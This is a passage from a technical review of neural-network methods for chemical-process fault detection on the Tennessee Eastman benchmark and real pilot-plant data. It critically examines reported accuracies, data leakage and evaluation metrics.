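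Another remedy is to let part of the network cover the entire table. *Improving Convolutional Neural Networks for Fault Diagnosis by Assimilating Global Features* (Al-Wahaibi and Lu, 2022) adds filters that run the table's full height or width. In their other 2022 paper, a parallel layer condenses the whole window into ten numbers and passes them on with the convolutional features. This helped small networks most. One with 657,730 parameters roughly matched a plain convolutional network with 1,653,744. Of two larger networks, the one with the ten numbers averaged 87.0% over 20 faults and the plain one averaged 86.7%, though the plain one had 1.5 times as many parameters. Depth seems to overcome most of the ordering problem, but it requires more parameters.

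Both of these larger networks have an output for each of the 20 faults but none for normal operation, so they did not have to distinguish faint faults from normal operation. They averaged 48% and 46% on faults 3, 9 and 15. A network that recognized the other 17 faults perfectly and guessed at random among these three would average 33% on them.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network takes in the window one sample at a time. It carries along a hidden state h, a list of numbers that summarizes the samples so far, and updates it with each new sample x:

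$$h_t=f(Wx_t+Rh_{t-1}+b)$$

After the twentieth sample, a softmax layer converts the last hidden state into a probability for each label. The order of the sensors makes no difference because the matrix W has a column for every variable. The same weights apply at every step, so a longer window doesn't need more weights.

Training such a network runs into the vanishing gradient problem again, this time along the time axis. If each step back multiplies the error signal by 0.8, only about 1% of it is left after 20 steps, and the network learns next to nothing from the beginning of the window. The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell reduces the problem with a separate memory c and three gates, each a set of numbers between 0 and 1:

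$$i_t=\sigma(W_ix_t+R_ih_{t-1}+b_i)$$

$$f_t=\sigma(W_fx_t+R_fh_{t-1}+b_f)$$

$$o_t=\sigma(W_ox_t+R_oh_{t-1}+b_o)$$

$$g_t=\tanh(W_gx_t+R_gh_{t-1}+b_g)$$

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory is kept, the input gate i sets how much of the new candidate g is added, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory reaches the hidden state.

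After training, one memory element might register that the controller is moving the valve signal while the temperature doesn't respond. If the input gate is 0.9 and the candidate 0.8 at that moment, an empty memory takes the value 0.72. Over the next ten samples the input gate stays shut and the forget gate is 0.99, so the value decays to 0.65. When the valve jumps, the output gate opens to 0.9 and the hidden state becomes 0.9 × tanh(0.65), or about 0.51. The network can then use the stall and the jump together. With the forget gate at 0.99, 82% of a stored value remains after 20 samples and 22% after 150.

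Ahang and colleagues cite a test in which a simple four-layer recurrent network averaged 92.5% and could not detect fault 15, while an LSTM network raised the average to 95%. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has fewer gates than an LSTM and no separate memory. In another comparison from the same review, the GRU reached 95.9% and the LSTM 95%. Recurrent layers are still in use. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, published in November 2026, uses a GRU layer to handle time within a graph network.

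Park, Di Marco and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis Using Combined Autoencoder and Long Short-Term Memory Network*, rebuilt Wu and Zhao's convolutional network and compared it with an LSTM on their own simulations of 20 faults. The LSTM classified 91.9% correctly and the convolutional network 76.4%. Much of the gap came from faults 3, 4 and 5. Park and colleagues attributed the gap to patterns that last longer than an hour. However, the convolutional network had windows of exactly one hour, while the LSTM's input began two hours before the first alarm, so the test does not separate the effect of window length from that of network design.

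Their explanation fits poorly with other results, however. Lu and Al-Wahaibi's plain convolutional network labelled 99.7% of the one-hour windows correctly for both fault 4 and fault 5. In *Convolutional Neural Nets in Chemical Engineering* (2021), a convolutional network with three-hour windows still had trouble with both faults and reached 75.6% overall. Differences in the simulated data or in training probably explain more of the gap than window length does. In Park and colleagues' test, the convolutional network did settle on the right label sooner for five faults, including the sticking reactor valve.

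A longer history can help a recurrent network. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* reports that average accuracy rose as the window grew, and uses a window of 150 samples, or seven and a half hours.

A bidirectional LSTM adds a second network that runs from the last sample of the window to the first. Each time step then has two hidden states, which the model joins end to end:

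$$H_t=[\overrightarrow{h}_t,\overleftarrow{h}_t]$$

A bidirectional layer can also read the window backward because the plant has already recorded all of it. The description of a stall in the middle of the window can then include the jump that ended it. The layer needs about twice as many weights as one that reads only forward. Lu and colleagues follow a bidirectional layer with an ordinary LSTM layer, a fully connected layer and "extra trees", a collection of randomized decision trees that picks the label. They report an average detection rate of 98.46%. Ahang and colleagues also list a study that built bidirectional networks from three kinds of cell, with averages of 91.0% for simple units, 92.3% for LSTM and 92.7% for GRU. All three ran in both directions, so these figures don't show how much the backward pass contributes.

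### Autoencoders

An autoencoder can do without examples of faults. It squeezes its input through a narrow layer and then tries to rebuild it. In the version that Park and colleagues used, the input is a single sample:

$$m=\tanh(W_1x+b_1),\qquad \hat{x}=\tanh(W_2m+b_2)$$

The compressed version m has fewer numbers than x, so the network can reconstruct a sample well only by using the regular relations between variables. Engineers train it only on data from normal operation. When the valve sticks, the usual relation between valve signal and temperature breaks down, and the reconstructed sample x̂ no longer matches x. PCA works similarly, and its SPE is a squared reconstruction error. Unlike PCA, an autoencoder can fit curved relations between variables, which helps where control loops have produced them in the normal data. To process a whole window, the engineer can join its 1,040 numbers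 into one input or use recurrent layers to compress and reconstruct it.

As with PCA, engineers can set the alarm threshold from normal data. They compute the reconstruction error on normal samples held out from training and choose a limit that, for instance, 1% of them exceed.

A large reconstruction error shows only that the input is unlike the training data. A sticking valve, a broken sensor and a deliberate change in production rate can all cause one, so an autoencoder trained only on normal operation detects faults but cannot identify which fault occurred.

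Park and colleagues used an LSTM to identify the fault after an autoencoder had raised an alarm. They chose the alarm threshold on labelled validation data that included faults, so their detector relied partly on fault labels. They report a precision of 0.96, a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.39. These figures are consistent only if "positive" means normal, in which case the autoencoder flagged about 1% of normal samples and missed 39% of faulty ones. Park and colleagues instead take the false positive rate to mean that the autoencoder often flagged normal samples. But each run contained 110 hours of normal operation and 10 hours of a fault, so if the autoencoder had flagged 39% of the normal samples, about four in five of its alarms would have been false, and the precision could not have been 0.96.

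The autoencoder is a more useful detector than the paper suggests in one respect, because it rarely raises false alarms. It is worse in another, because the LSTM only checks samples that raised an alarm, so it can correct false alarms but not missed faults. On a separate set of industrial data, the recall and the false positive rate were both 0.99, which means the autoencoder put nearly every sample in the same class, whichever class is treated as positive.

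The supervised autoencoder adds a label to the output. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* builds one from LSTM layers and trains it to minimize a weighted sum:

$$L=\lambda_1\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2-\lambda_2\sum_k y_k\log p_k+\lambda_3\lVert W\rVert^2$$

Here y_k is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest, p_k is the probability that the softmax layer assigns to label k, and the last term penalizes large weights. The rebuilding term keeps the compressed features close to the data, while the label term, which the pretraining of a deep belief network lacks, makes them useful for telling faults apart. The supervised version can identify fault types, but it needs labelled examples of each one. *Explainability* (2021) describes a related network that uses only the 24 most relevant variables.

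### Transformers

Transformers come from language processing, where they relate each word of a text to all the others. For a fault classifier, the "words" are the time steps of the window. The network turns each sample into a query q, a key k and a value v, three lists of d numbers, and stacks them as the rows of the matrices Q, K and V. Attention then computes

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

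The network scores each query against every key, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a window holds 20 samples, and the last one, taken just after a valve jump, scores 4 against the sample from an earlier jump and 0 against the other 19, including itself. The earlier jump then receives a weight of 74% and each of the others 1.4%, so the new description of sample 20 consists largely of information about that jump. An LSTM would have to carry the same information through every step in between.

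Attention alone ignores order. Shuffling the samples would leave each one's weights unchanged, so a stall followed by a jump would look the same as the reverse. Designers therefore usually add a position code to every sample. *A Learning-based Hybrid System Approach for Detecting Contingencies in Distribution Grids* (2025) shows the typical sequence on windows of power-grid measurements: position codes, several layers of attention, an average over all time steps, and a label. Long windows require much more computation because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length, from 400 for 20 samples to 22,500 for 150.

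Pal and colleagues put a convolutional layer in front of two such attention blocks. The layer has 64 filters, each spanning three time steps and all 52 variables, so the order of the sensors does not matter here either. They do not mention position codes. If the model has none, its only information about time order comes from these filters.

For comparison, they trained a three-layer LSTM network on the same windows, with the same preparation and training settings. They split the data by simulation run so that no run appeared in both the training and test sets. They left out faults 3, 9 and 15. They mention 19 classes but report results for 18, namely normal operation and 17 faults. Li and Shao also count 18 classes after dropping the same three faults from the 20-fault data, and the LSTM network's 43,788 parameters are consistent only with 18 outputs.

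The new model classified 99.92% of the test cases correctly and the LSTM network 99.86%. The rates for individual faults imply about 500 test cases per class, so the new model made roughly 7 errors in 9,000 cases and the LSTM network roughly 13. Six of the new model's errors were cases of fault 13, a slow drift in reaction rates, that it misclassified as fault 16. The LSTM network made about nine errors on fault 13 and four on fault 18. The new model was also more accurate on average over five random initializations, with standard deviations of 0.02 percentage points or less, so its advantage is probably not due to chance differences in the starting weights.

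The advantage is still very small, and the test did not include the hardest faults. The definition of a test case is also unclear. A tenth of 500 runs, cut into overlapping 50-sample windows, should give more than 22,000 cases per fault instead of 500. Perhaps each case is a whole run, which would be much easier to classify than a window from the first hours of a fault. Pal and colleagues regard the gain as a sign of greater robustness on difficult faults, but six fewer errors are weak evidence for that. They acknowledge that they tested only one simulated process, offline.

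### Labels, computing and window length

| Design | Labels | Computing | Window lengths in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Examples of every fault | All positions in parallel; 0.35 to 3.3 million parameters in the plain networks of Lu and Al-Wahaibi | 20 or 60 samples |
| LSTM | Examples of every fault | One time step after another; 43,788 parameters in Pal and colleagues' version | 50 samples in Pal and colleagues' test |
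| Autoencoder | Normal operation only, unless faults help set the threshold | Light, with one hidden layer in Park and colleagues' version | Single samples |
| Supervised LSTM autoencoder | Examples of every fault | One time step after another, with a rebuilding part to train as well | 150 samples |
| Convolution and transformer | Examples of every fault | All time steps in parallel; 45,010 parameters, but cost rises with the square of the window length | 50 samples |

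Pal and colleagues count parallel processing as an advantage of transformers over LSTM networks. It can shorten training but hardly matters once the model is running, because an LSTM has ample time to process 50 steps in sequence when a plant records a sample every three minutes. Labels are much scarcer than processing time, because real plants have so few recorded faults.

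## What a reported accuracy means

In their survey, Ahang and colleagues list an average detection rate of 88.2% for Wu and Zhao's convolutional network and 99.49% for a network of three stacked LSTM layers. They regard such comparisons as fair because every method ran on the Tennessee Eastman Process, but researchers also choose which faults to include, how to separate training data from test data, when to start counting and what to count. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the 11 points between these two networks.

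### Which faults count towards the average

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 99% of samples for each of 17 faults and 25% for each of the other three, faults 3, 9 and 15. Its average over all 20 faults is (17 × 99 + 3 × 25)/20, or about 88%. If the researchers leave out the three hard faults, the same classifier scores 99%.

Many researchers leave these faults out. *Explainability*, for example, reports a detection accuracy of 96.43% without them. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* reports averages with and without them, and warns that published protocols differ too much for direct comparison. Its mean score rises from 0.77 to 0.82 when the faults are left out, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Leaving out faults also gives the classifier fewer wrong labels to choose from.

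### Keeping the test data separate

A test should measure how a model performs on data that was not used to train it. Leakage occurs when the test data share something with the training data that new data from the plant would not share. The model can then score well by recognizing what it learned from the training data.

The crudest way to split the data is to assign individual samples to the training and test sets at random. A sample from 10:00 may go into the training set and one from 10:03 into the test set. Many readings barely change in three minutes, so the model can label the test sample by its resemblance to the training sample, without having learned anything general about the fault.

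Assigning windows at random has much the same effect. Two windows of L samples that start s samples apart share (L − s)/L of their content, so 20-sample windows that start one sample apart share 95%. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) found that scores from random splits fell as the step between windows grew. With all other settings equal, increasing the step from 2 samples to 20 lowered precision by a median of 0.042 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered precision by a median of 0.256. Part of the drop occurs because larger steps also leave fewer windows to train on. The paper proposes reporting the overlap beside every random-split score and treating that score as an upper bound.

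*Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) recommends cutting each recording into separate chunks, assigning whole chunks to training or test, and only then forming windows. No test window can then share a reading with a training window, but a training chunk and a test chunk may still come from the same run and share its peculiarities. Assigning whole runs to training or test avoids this. That is easy with the collection by Rieth and colleagues, which has 1,000 runs per fault. The Illinois files have only two runs per fault, so a clean test has to keep the original division into one training run and one test run.

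### How much leakage can add

The best measurements come from another kind of fault diagnosis, the detection of damaged bearings from their vibrations. Every bearing vibrates in its own way, so a network may learn to recognize a particular damaged bearing instead of the damage. In earlier studies, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 40% and 60% when the test used bearings that were not in the training data. But the networks in those tests had also trained on fewer bearings, which alone could have lowered their accuracy.

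Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, removed this doubt by keeping each trained network fixed and changing only the test set. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen sample with a given fault higher than a randomly chosen sample without it. Guessing gives 50%. The table shows their averages for a convolutional network that reads the raw vibration signal.

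| Data set | New bearings | Known bearings, other recordings | Unused part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottawa | 87.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| Paderborn | 54.3% | 86.9% | 98.6% |
| Case Western Reserve | 63.2% | 100% | 100% |

The middle column shows results under different operating conditions for the Paderborn and Case Western bearings, and with more severe damage for part of the Ottawa test. In the right-hand column, the test segments do not overlap the training segments. On the Paderborn data, the same network looks almost useless or almost perfect depending on the test set.

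Leakage can also make the worse method score higher. Vieira and colleagues built an artificial data set in which no classifier could exceed 90.3% accuracy on new bearings. When they tested on bearings from the training set, both of their classifiers scored above that limit, and logistic regression beat a small decision tree. On new bearings, the tree did better once the training set held at least four bearings. A network with many parameters can memorize more, so comparisons with leakage may favour deep learning over simpler methods.

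Recent papers still have this problem. Vieira and colleagues examined 18 bearing papers from 2025, all with results above 94%. Eight used a random split of the data, nine used a split by operating condition, and one did not describe its split.

This evidence does not justify subtracting 40 points from every Tennessee Eastman score. All simulated runs come from an identical plant and differ only in their random disturbances, so a run probably has fewer distinguishing features than a bearing. However, the Illinois files contain only one training run per fault. Anything peculiar to that run predicts the label perfectly during training, and under a random split, learning it raises the network's test score.

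Even a split by run only tests a detector on new runs under familiar conditions. In *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection*, Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026) re-examined their own research programme's leak detector for a six-metre loop carrying air and water. It was 93.3% accurate on later parts of recordings from known flow conditions. When they withheld each of 15 flow conditions from training in turn, accuracy fell to 59.1% and the false alarm rate rose from zero to 34.1%. The original detector also received the flow rates as inputs, but removing them explained only 3.5 points of the drop. Suleiman and colleagues still regard the 93.3% as a measure of how well the detector works under conditions it already knows.

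### The hours around the start of a fault

The labels supplied by Rieth and colleagues mark the 160 normal samples at the start of each 960-sample test run as faulty. If researchers use these labels uncorrected, a perfect detector scores 83.3%, while one that flags every sample as faulty scores 100%.

Samples taken just after a fault starts cause a subtler problem. In fault 13 the reaction rates drift slowly, so the plant is still practically normal in the first few samples, and no detector could reasonably flag them. It is sensible for researchers to make some allowance for this, but doing so changes the score. A detector that misses the first 40 of 800 faulty samples and catches the rest has a detection rate of 95%, or 100% if the researchers start counting two hours after the fault begins.

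### When most samples are normal

Accuracy is the share of samples that a model labels correctly, and it depends heavily on how common each answer is. Li and Shao trained 18 networks, each of which decides whether a sample belongs to one particular state (normal operation or one of 17 faults). If the states are equally common, a network that always answers "no" is right 17 times out of 18, or 94.4% of the time. After Li and Shao compressed the networks by making groups of weights share one value, 10 of the 18 scored exactly 94.4%, so those 10 may have stopped recognizing their states altogether. The paper's headline result, an accuracy "over 94%" after stronger compression, is therefore weak evidence that the networks still work.

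The imbalance is far greater in a working plant. Take a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%, in a plant where one sample in 1,000 is faulty. Among 100,000 samples, 100 are faulty and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 normal samples. The share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{95}{95+999}\approx 8.7\%$$

At one sample every three minutes, the operator gets about five false alarms a day. In a standard test run, where five-sixths of the samples are faulty, 99.8% of the same detector's alarms would be real. Precision figures from the benchmark therefore don't carry over to a plant. Accuracy doesn't help either, because a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate in this plant.

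Counting samples also makes the detector look better than it is. If one sample in 1,000 is faulty, a year's faulty samples could all come from a single fault lasting about nine hours. The operator would then see one real event and about 1,750 false flags. Suleiman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many false alarms start to dismiss the genuine ones.

An engineer can cut false alarms by waiting for three flags in a row, but this delays the warning of a real fault. If errors were independent, three false flags would occur in a row about once in a million samples, or once in almost six years. Real errors cluster, because an unusual but harmless disturbance can last for hours, so the improvement would be smaller.

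### Detection delay

Detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to the first alarm that counts as a detection. A single alarm is a poor criterion because it may be a false alarm that happened to come after the fault began. Researchers can instead require several consecutive alarms, or a label that no longer changes.

We can infer little about the delay from the detection rate. Two detectors that each miss 40 of the 800 faulty samples in a run both have a detection rate of 95%. But one could miss every twentieth sample and raise its first flag within minutes, while the other could miss the first 40 and raise no flag for two hours.

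The delay can be much longer when a network classifies whole runs. Šprogar and Verber (2023), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained a three-layer LSTM network to give each run one label, leaving out faults 3, 9 and 15. The network labelled 99.73% of 9,000 separate test runs correctly, but it used all 48 hours of each run, 40 of them after the fault began. They then gave it only the beginning of each run and extended this step by step. For each state of the plant, they took the run whose label was slowest to settle. These labels settled on average 477 samples, or nearly 24 hours, after the time at which faults begin, though a typical run would settle sooner.

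They also trained the same design on windows of five samples, or 15 minutes. Its accuracy was lower, at 97.88%, but on the validation runs it returned to 95% accuracy 2 hours and 45 minutes after the faults began, while the whole-run network took almost 15 hours. The difference arises because training with one label for a whole run doesn't penalize a network for relying on the last few hours, when most faults are easiest to recognize.

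The same caution applies to Pal and colleagues' results. The number of test cases suggests that each was a whole run. If so, the accuracies above 99.8% don't measure how early either of their models would warn of a fault.

Some methods need a long record by design. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) describes a method that learns how strongly each valve or other actuator affects the plant and looks for changes in that effect. The method identified the affected actuator in all 249 evaluations of the sticking reactor valve (83 runs, each with three trained models). But every estimate uses 19.2 hours of data, and the score comes from the check at the end of the recording. A maintenance crew could plan a valve repair on that timescale, but an operator who is losing reactor cooling could not wait that long.

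### The November 2026 benchmark

IFP Energies nouvelles, a French energy research institute, operates pilot plants whose settings change often. As a first step towards monitoring these plants, *Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods on the simulated plant, five for detection and three for diagnosis.

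In diagnosis, a bidirectional LSTM classifier reached 98.76% accuracy. XGBoost and a random forest, which both combine many decision trees, reached 93% and 91%. The classifiers chose among 20 faults, with no label for normal operation. If the LSTM's accuracy covers all 20 faults in equal numbers, it must have averaged at least 91.7% on faults 3, 9 and 15, even if it classified the others perfectly. Ammar Khodja and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for validation but don't report whether they kept each run entirely on one side of the split. Leakage is therefore possible, but the paper doesn't establish that it occurred.

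The detection results are more surprising, because a set of linear regressions beat the autoencoder on all 17 listed faults. All five methods learned from normal data alone. The regression method, which the paper calls ensemble learning, predicts each variable from all the others and raises an alarm when the combined prediction error is too large. It scored 99.69% against the autoencoder's 85.94% for the sticking reactor valve, and 69.37% against 10.41% for fault 19. It also beat an LSTM detector on most of the faults.

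The paper's text gives a range of 80% to 100% for the regressions, but its table shows them between 65% and 70% on five faults (10, 11, 16, 19 and 20). The table omits faults 3, 9 and 15. Most of its percentages are multiples of 1/960, which suggests that each is based on a single 48-hour run, although the text mentions 200 days of simulation.

Some of the scores are also too low to be accuracies. A detector that never raises an alarm is right about the 160 normal samples among the 960 in a test run, so its accuracy is 16.7%. The autoencoder scores only 10.41% on fault 19, and a version of PCA scores 8.85%. The calculation for these methods probably treated all 960 samples as faulty, which would make 10.41% the share of samples that the autoencoder flagged. This would also explain why the autoencoder never exceeds 86.04%, even on abrupt faults. Flagging all 800 faulty samples would give 83.3%,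 and false alarms during the first eight hours, before the fault starts, would account for the rest.

The regressions' scores don't fit that calculation. To reach 99.69% that way, they would have had to flag nearly every normal sample, and then their scores on other faults could hardly be as low as 65%. The table therefore probably compares two different quantities. Recalculated as an accuracy, the autoencoder's score on the sticking reactor valve would be about 97%, close to the regressions' 99.69%. On fault 19 it would be about 22%, still far behind the regressions. The regressions are probably more accurate, but by much less on the easy faults than the table shows.

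### The dispute over faults 3, 9 and 15

Li and Shao exclude these three faults because, they say, nothing observable changes in the data. The stacked LSTM network in the survey by Ahang and colleagues, however, would have to detect at least 96% of the samples from these three to average 99.49% over all faults. Gao, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults*, report an average above 96% on them without training on any fault examples. They also cite detection rates of 96%, 92% and 70% for an earlier network that did train on fault examples.

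| Method | Fault examples in training | Data behind each decision | Result on the hard faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, as tested by Gao and colleagues | No | 1 sample | Flags 5.7% of fault 3 and 7.7% of fault 9 |
| *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* | No | 50 samples | Area under the ROC curve of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.52 |
| Full method of Gao and colleagues | No | About 300 samples | Detects more than 96% on average |
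| Deep belief network in *A Hybrid Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Strategy for Chemical Processes* | Yes | 1 filtered sample | Must diagnose more than 73% on average to reach its overall score |

There is fairly direct evidence that using a longer record explains a good part of the disagreement. In Gao and colleagues' test, PCA flagged only 1.7% of normal samples, so its rates of 5.7% and 7.7% suggest a weak signal. Their full method passes the outputs of PCA and similar detectors through two stages of 150-sample windows, so each decision draws on about 15 hours of data. Averaging makes small shifts easier to detect. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations is lost in the noise of a single sample, but the average of 150 independent samples has a standard deviation 0.08 times as large, so the same shift becomes 2.4 standard deviations. Successive samples of plant data are not independent, which weakens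 the effect but does not remove it.

The length of the test also helped raise the reported accuracy. Gao and colleagues let each of these faults run for 100 hours, or 2,000 samples, so a detector could raise no alarm for the first four hours and still score 96%. In the usual 40-hour test, the same delay would reduce its score to 90%. They also used only one test run per fault.

The graph network's chance-level scores are weak evidence for the opposite view, because the network subtracts each window's average from the readings, which removes any constant shift. It scored only 0.515 on fault 4, a step change that PCA detects almost perfectly in Gao and colleagues' test.

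Leakage is certain for the deep belief network. Its training and test sets contained parts of the same runs, and the researchers applied the wavelet filter before they split the data. The filter mixes each reading with its neighbours, so some test samples carried traces of training samples. The researchers did not repeat the test with whole runs held out, so it is unknown how many percentage points the leakage added to the reported accuracy. Leakage is only suspected for the stacked LSTM network and for the bidirectional LSTM in the November 2026 benchmark.

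The data may differ as well. Sun and colleagues found that PCA with all 52 directions, which measures a sample's Mahalanobis distance from normal operation, detected every sample of fault 5 in the Illinois files. Gao and colleagues used three variants of this distance on their own simulation, and none flagged more than 2.1% of the fault 5 samples. The two simulations evidently produce different versions of this fault. The same could be true of faults 3, 9 and 15, although no one has shown it.

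High detection rates on these faults also mean little without a false alarm rate, since a detector that flags every sample as faulty detects all three. A classifier with no label for normal operation only has to tell them apart from other faults, not from a healthy plant. *Hierarchical Deep Recurrent Neural Network based Method for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* notes that the plant's responses to the three are similar but not identical, and attributes the confusion between them to measurement noise.

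The label "undetectable" is fair when a detector sees one sample, or perhaps an hour of data, but too strong when it sees half a day. Claims of 95% or more from short records deserve suspicion until someone reproduces them with whole runs held out and reports the false alarm rate and the delay. A warning after 15 hours could still leave time to repair the sticking condenser valve in fault 15.

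## Results on real plants, new operating conditions and unknown faults

In most of the tests described so far, researchers trained and tested a classifier on the same simulated plant, in the same production mode, with faults from the same list. In a working plant, sensors are noisier than simulated ones, operators change the production rate and the product mix, and faults eventually occur that nobody has recorded before.

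### Why plant records contain few labelled faults

Real faults are rare, and causing them on purpose in production equipment is too expensive and dangerous. Companies also keep most of their records secret because they reveal instrumentation, operating conditions and control strategies. *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* cites a review in which only 12% of the monitoring methods had been applied to real industrial data. *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) notes that the shortage of data hurts machine learning more than classical methods, which need data mainly for testing.

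Even a company with decades of records may have few usable labels. A log may record when a crew replaced a valve, but not when the valve began to stick. Normal operation can also produce unusual readings, so an outsider can't label them all as faults. In *From Data to Alarms*, Fáber, Mojto and colleagues (2024) worked with a large industrial data set and had to assume the labels based on the concentration of isobutane. A test against such labels partly measures how well the detector reproduces the rule used to assign them.

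### NoBOOM and the Straubing pilot plant

In *NoBOOM*, Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published what they describe as the first collection of real chemical process data for anomaly detection. Anomaly detection means finding any departure from normal operation without naming the fault. The collection includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF, along with data from laboratory and pilot plants. Some details of the BASF process remain confidential, but the collection documents the equipment, the operation and each anomaly for the smaller plants.

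One of the laboratory data sets covers 119 batch distillation runs, some with deliberately induced faults. A batch run never settles into a steady state, so a detector has to learn what is normal at each stage.

The pilot data come from a continuous distillation plant at the Technical University of Munich's campus in Straubing. It can process five tonnes a year and has two columns, a decanter, and 34 sensors and actuators that record every 30 seconds. *Steady state time series data from a continuous distillation plant* (2025) lists 28 experiments totalling 630 hours. About 520 hours are runs with plain water, 80 are separations of n-butanol from water, and the remaining 30 are from a process with poly(oxymethylene) ethers (OME).

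Pipes clogged, liquid levels became unstable, instruments failed and operators made mistakes. The researchers induced any types of anomaly that didn't occur on their own. They recorded when each fault began, when it first showed in the data and when the plant returned to normal. Hardly any production record would include all these times.

### Thirty detectors on real data

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, presented in June 2026, tested 26 deep and 4 classical detectors on the three Straubing data sets and on the Tennessee Eastman Process. The detectors look for abnormal states but do not diagnose faults. The benchmark did not include the BASF data, so its results describe a pilot plant rather than a production plant.

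It reports two scores. The F1-score combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with recall (the share of faults that the detector catches):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The version used here compares intervals rather than single samples. If a fault lasts from 10:00 to 11:00 and the alarm from 10:30 to 11:30, half of the alarm is correct and it covers half of the fault, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. The F1-score depends on where the engineer sets the alarm threshold, while the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes precision over all thresholds.

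| Data set | Faulty share of test data | Mean F1 | Best F1 | Mean AUPRC | Best AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 0.445 |
| OME | 36% | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 | 0.597 |
| Water | 25% | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 | 0.323 |
| Tennessee Eastman, 2026 | not given | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 | 0.961 |

The average F1-score over the three pilot data sets is 0.532, and the average AUPRC is 0.361. In their earlier study of the simulated plant, *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), Hartung, Franks and colleagues found F1-scores between 0.907 and 0.970 and AUPRC values between 0.917 and 0.991 for 27 networks. They scored single samples in that study, so its figures are not directly comparable with those from 2026.

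The 2023 scores are less impressive than they look. One of the 27 networks was an untrained LSTM autoencoder with random weights, which the researchers included as a baseline. Its F1 was 0.9333, and seven trained networks matched it to four decimal places. This suggests that all eight behaved the same way, most likely because their thresholds were so low that they flagged every sample. A detector that did so would score 0.9333 if 87.5% of the samples were faulty, which is close to the 83.3% in a standard test run. Flagging every sample would not explain the untrained network's AUPRC of 0.979, however. That score probably reflects how far many simulated faults push the readings from their usual values, which even a random network can detect.

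For the pilot data, the same calculation with the ordinary sample-by-sample formulas gives a permanent alarm an F1 of 0.58 on butanol, 0.53 on OME and 0.40 on water. Random scores would give an AUPRC equal to the share of faulty samples, which is 0.41, 0.36 and 0.25 respectively. The average detector was below the random level on two of the three data sets. The comparison is only approximate because interval scoring is stricter in some respects, but a typical detector seems to have learned little about the butanol and water faults.

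### Why the scores fell

*Beyond Tennessee Eastman* attributes the drop to three properties of real plants:

- Faults develop gradually and may stay within normal variation for a long time.
- Controllers hide faults by moving their effects into flow rates and heating power.
- Sensor noise is 5 to 20 times as strong as in the simulation.

The paper overstates the contrast in control. It describes the simulated plant as often running without control, although the plant would soon shut down without it. Most of the simulated faults aren't step changes either. The differences in noise and duration are more convincing. A simulated fault normally lasts until the end of the run, whereas many of the pilot plant's faults came and went.

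Some of the drop comes from how the scores are calculated, because both F1 and AUPRC rise with the share of faulty samples. The benchmark's supporting document counts an entire run of fault 7 as faulty, although the pressure doesn't react until about sample 170. The fall from 0.859 to 0.532 therefore can't be attributed entirely to the move to a real plant. The results on the pilot data are still poor, and they are the better guide to what an operator could expect.

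### Why no method led throughout

*Supporting Information for Beyond Tennessee Eastman* (Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues, 2026) ranks all 30 methods. LSTM-2S2-P, an LSTM network that predicts the next readings, had the best F1 on the butanol and water data but came 28th on both OME and the simulated plant, so anyone choosing a detector by its simulator score would have discarded it. A variational autoencoder with LSTM layers, which learns a probability distribution for its compressed features, came first on OME and the simulator but 23rd on butanol.

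The butanol process responds over 10 to 30 minutes and the OME process over 30 to 60, so a window that suits the butanol process may be too short for the OME process. A longer window makes detection more reliable but delays the alarm.

The ranking also depends on the metric. On OME, a method called GenAD had the best AUPRC (0.597) but the second-worst F1 (0.331). It evidently gave faulty samples higher anomaly scores than normal ones, but its threshold was poorly set. Only 4% of the OME training data were anomalous, against 36% of the test data, so a threshold chosen on the training data could easily have been too strict.

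Many methods with different ranks also have nearly the same score. On the water data, the methods in 9th to 25th place all scored between 0.428 and 0.443. Retraining them with different random initial weights might reorder them completely.

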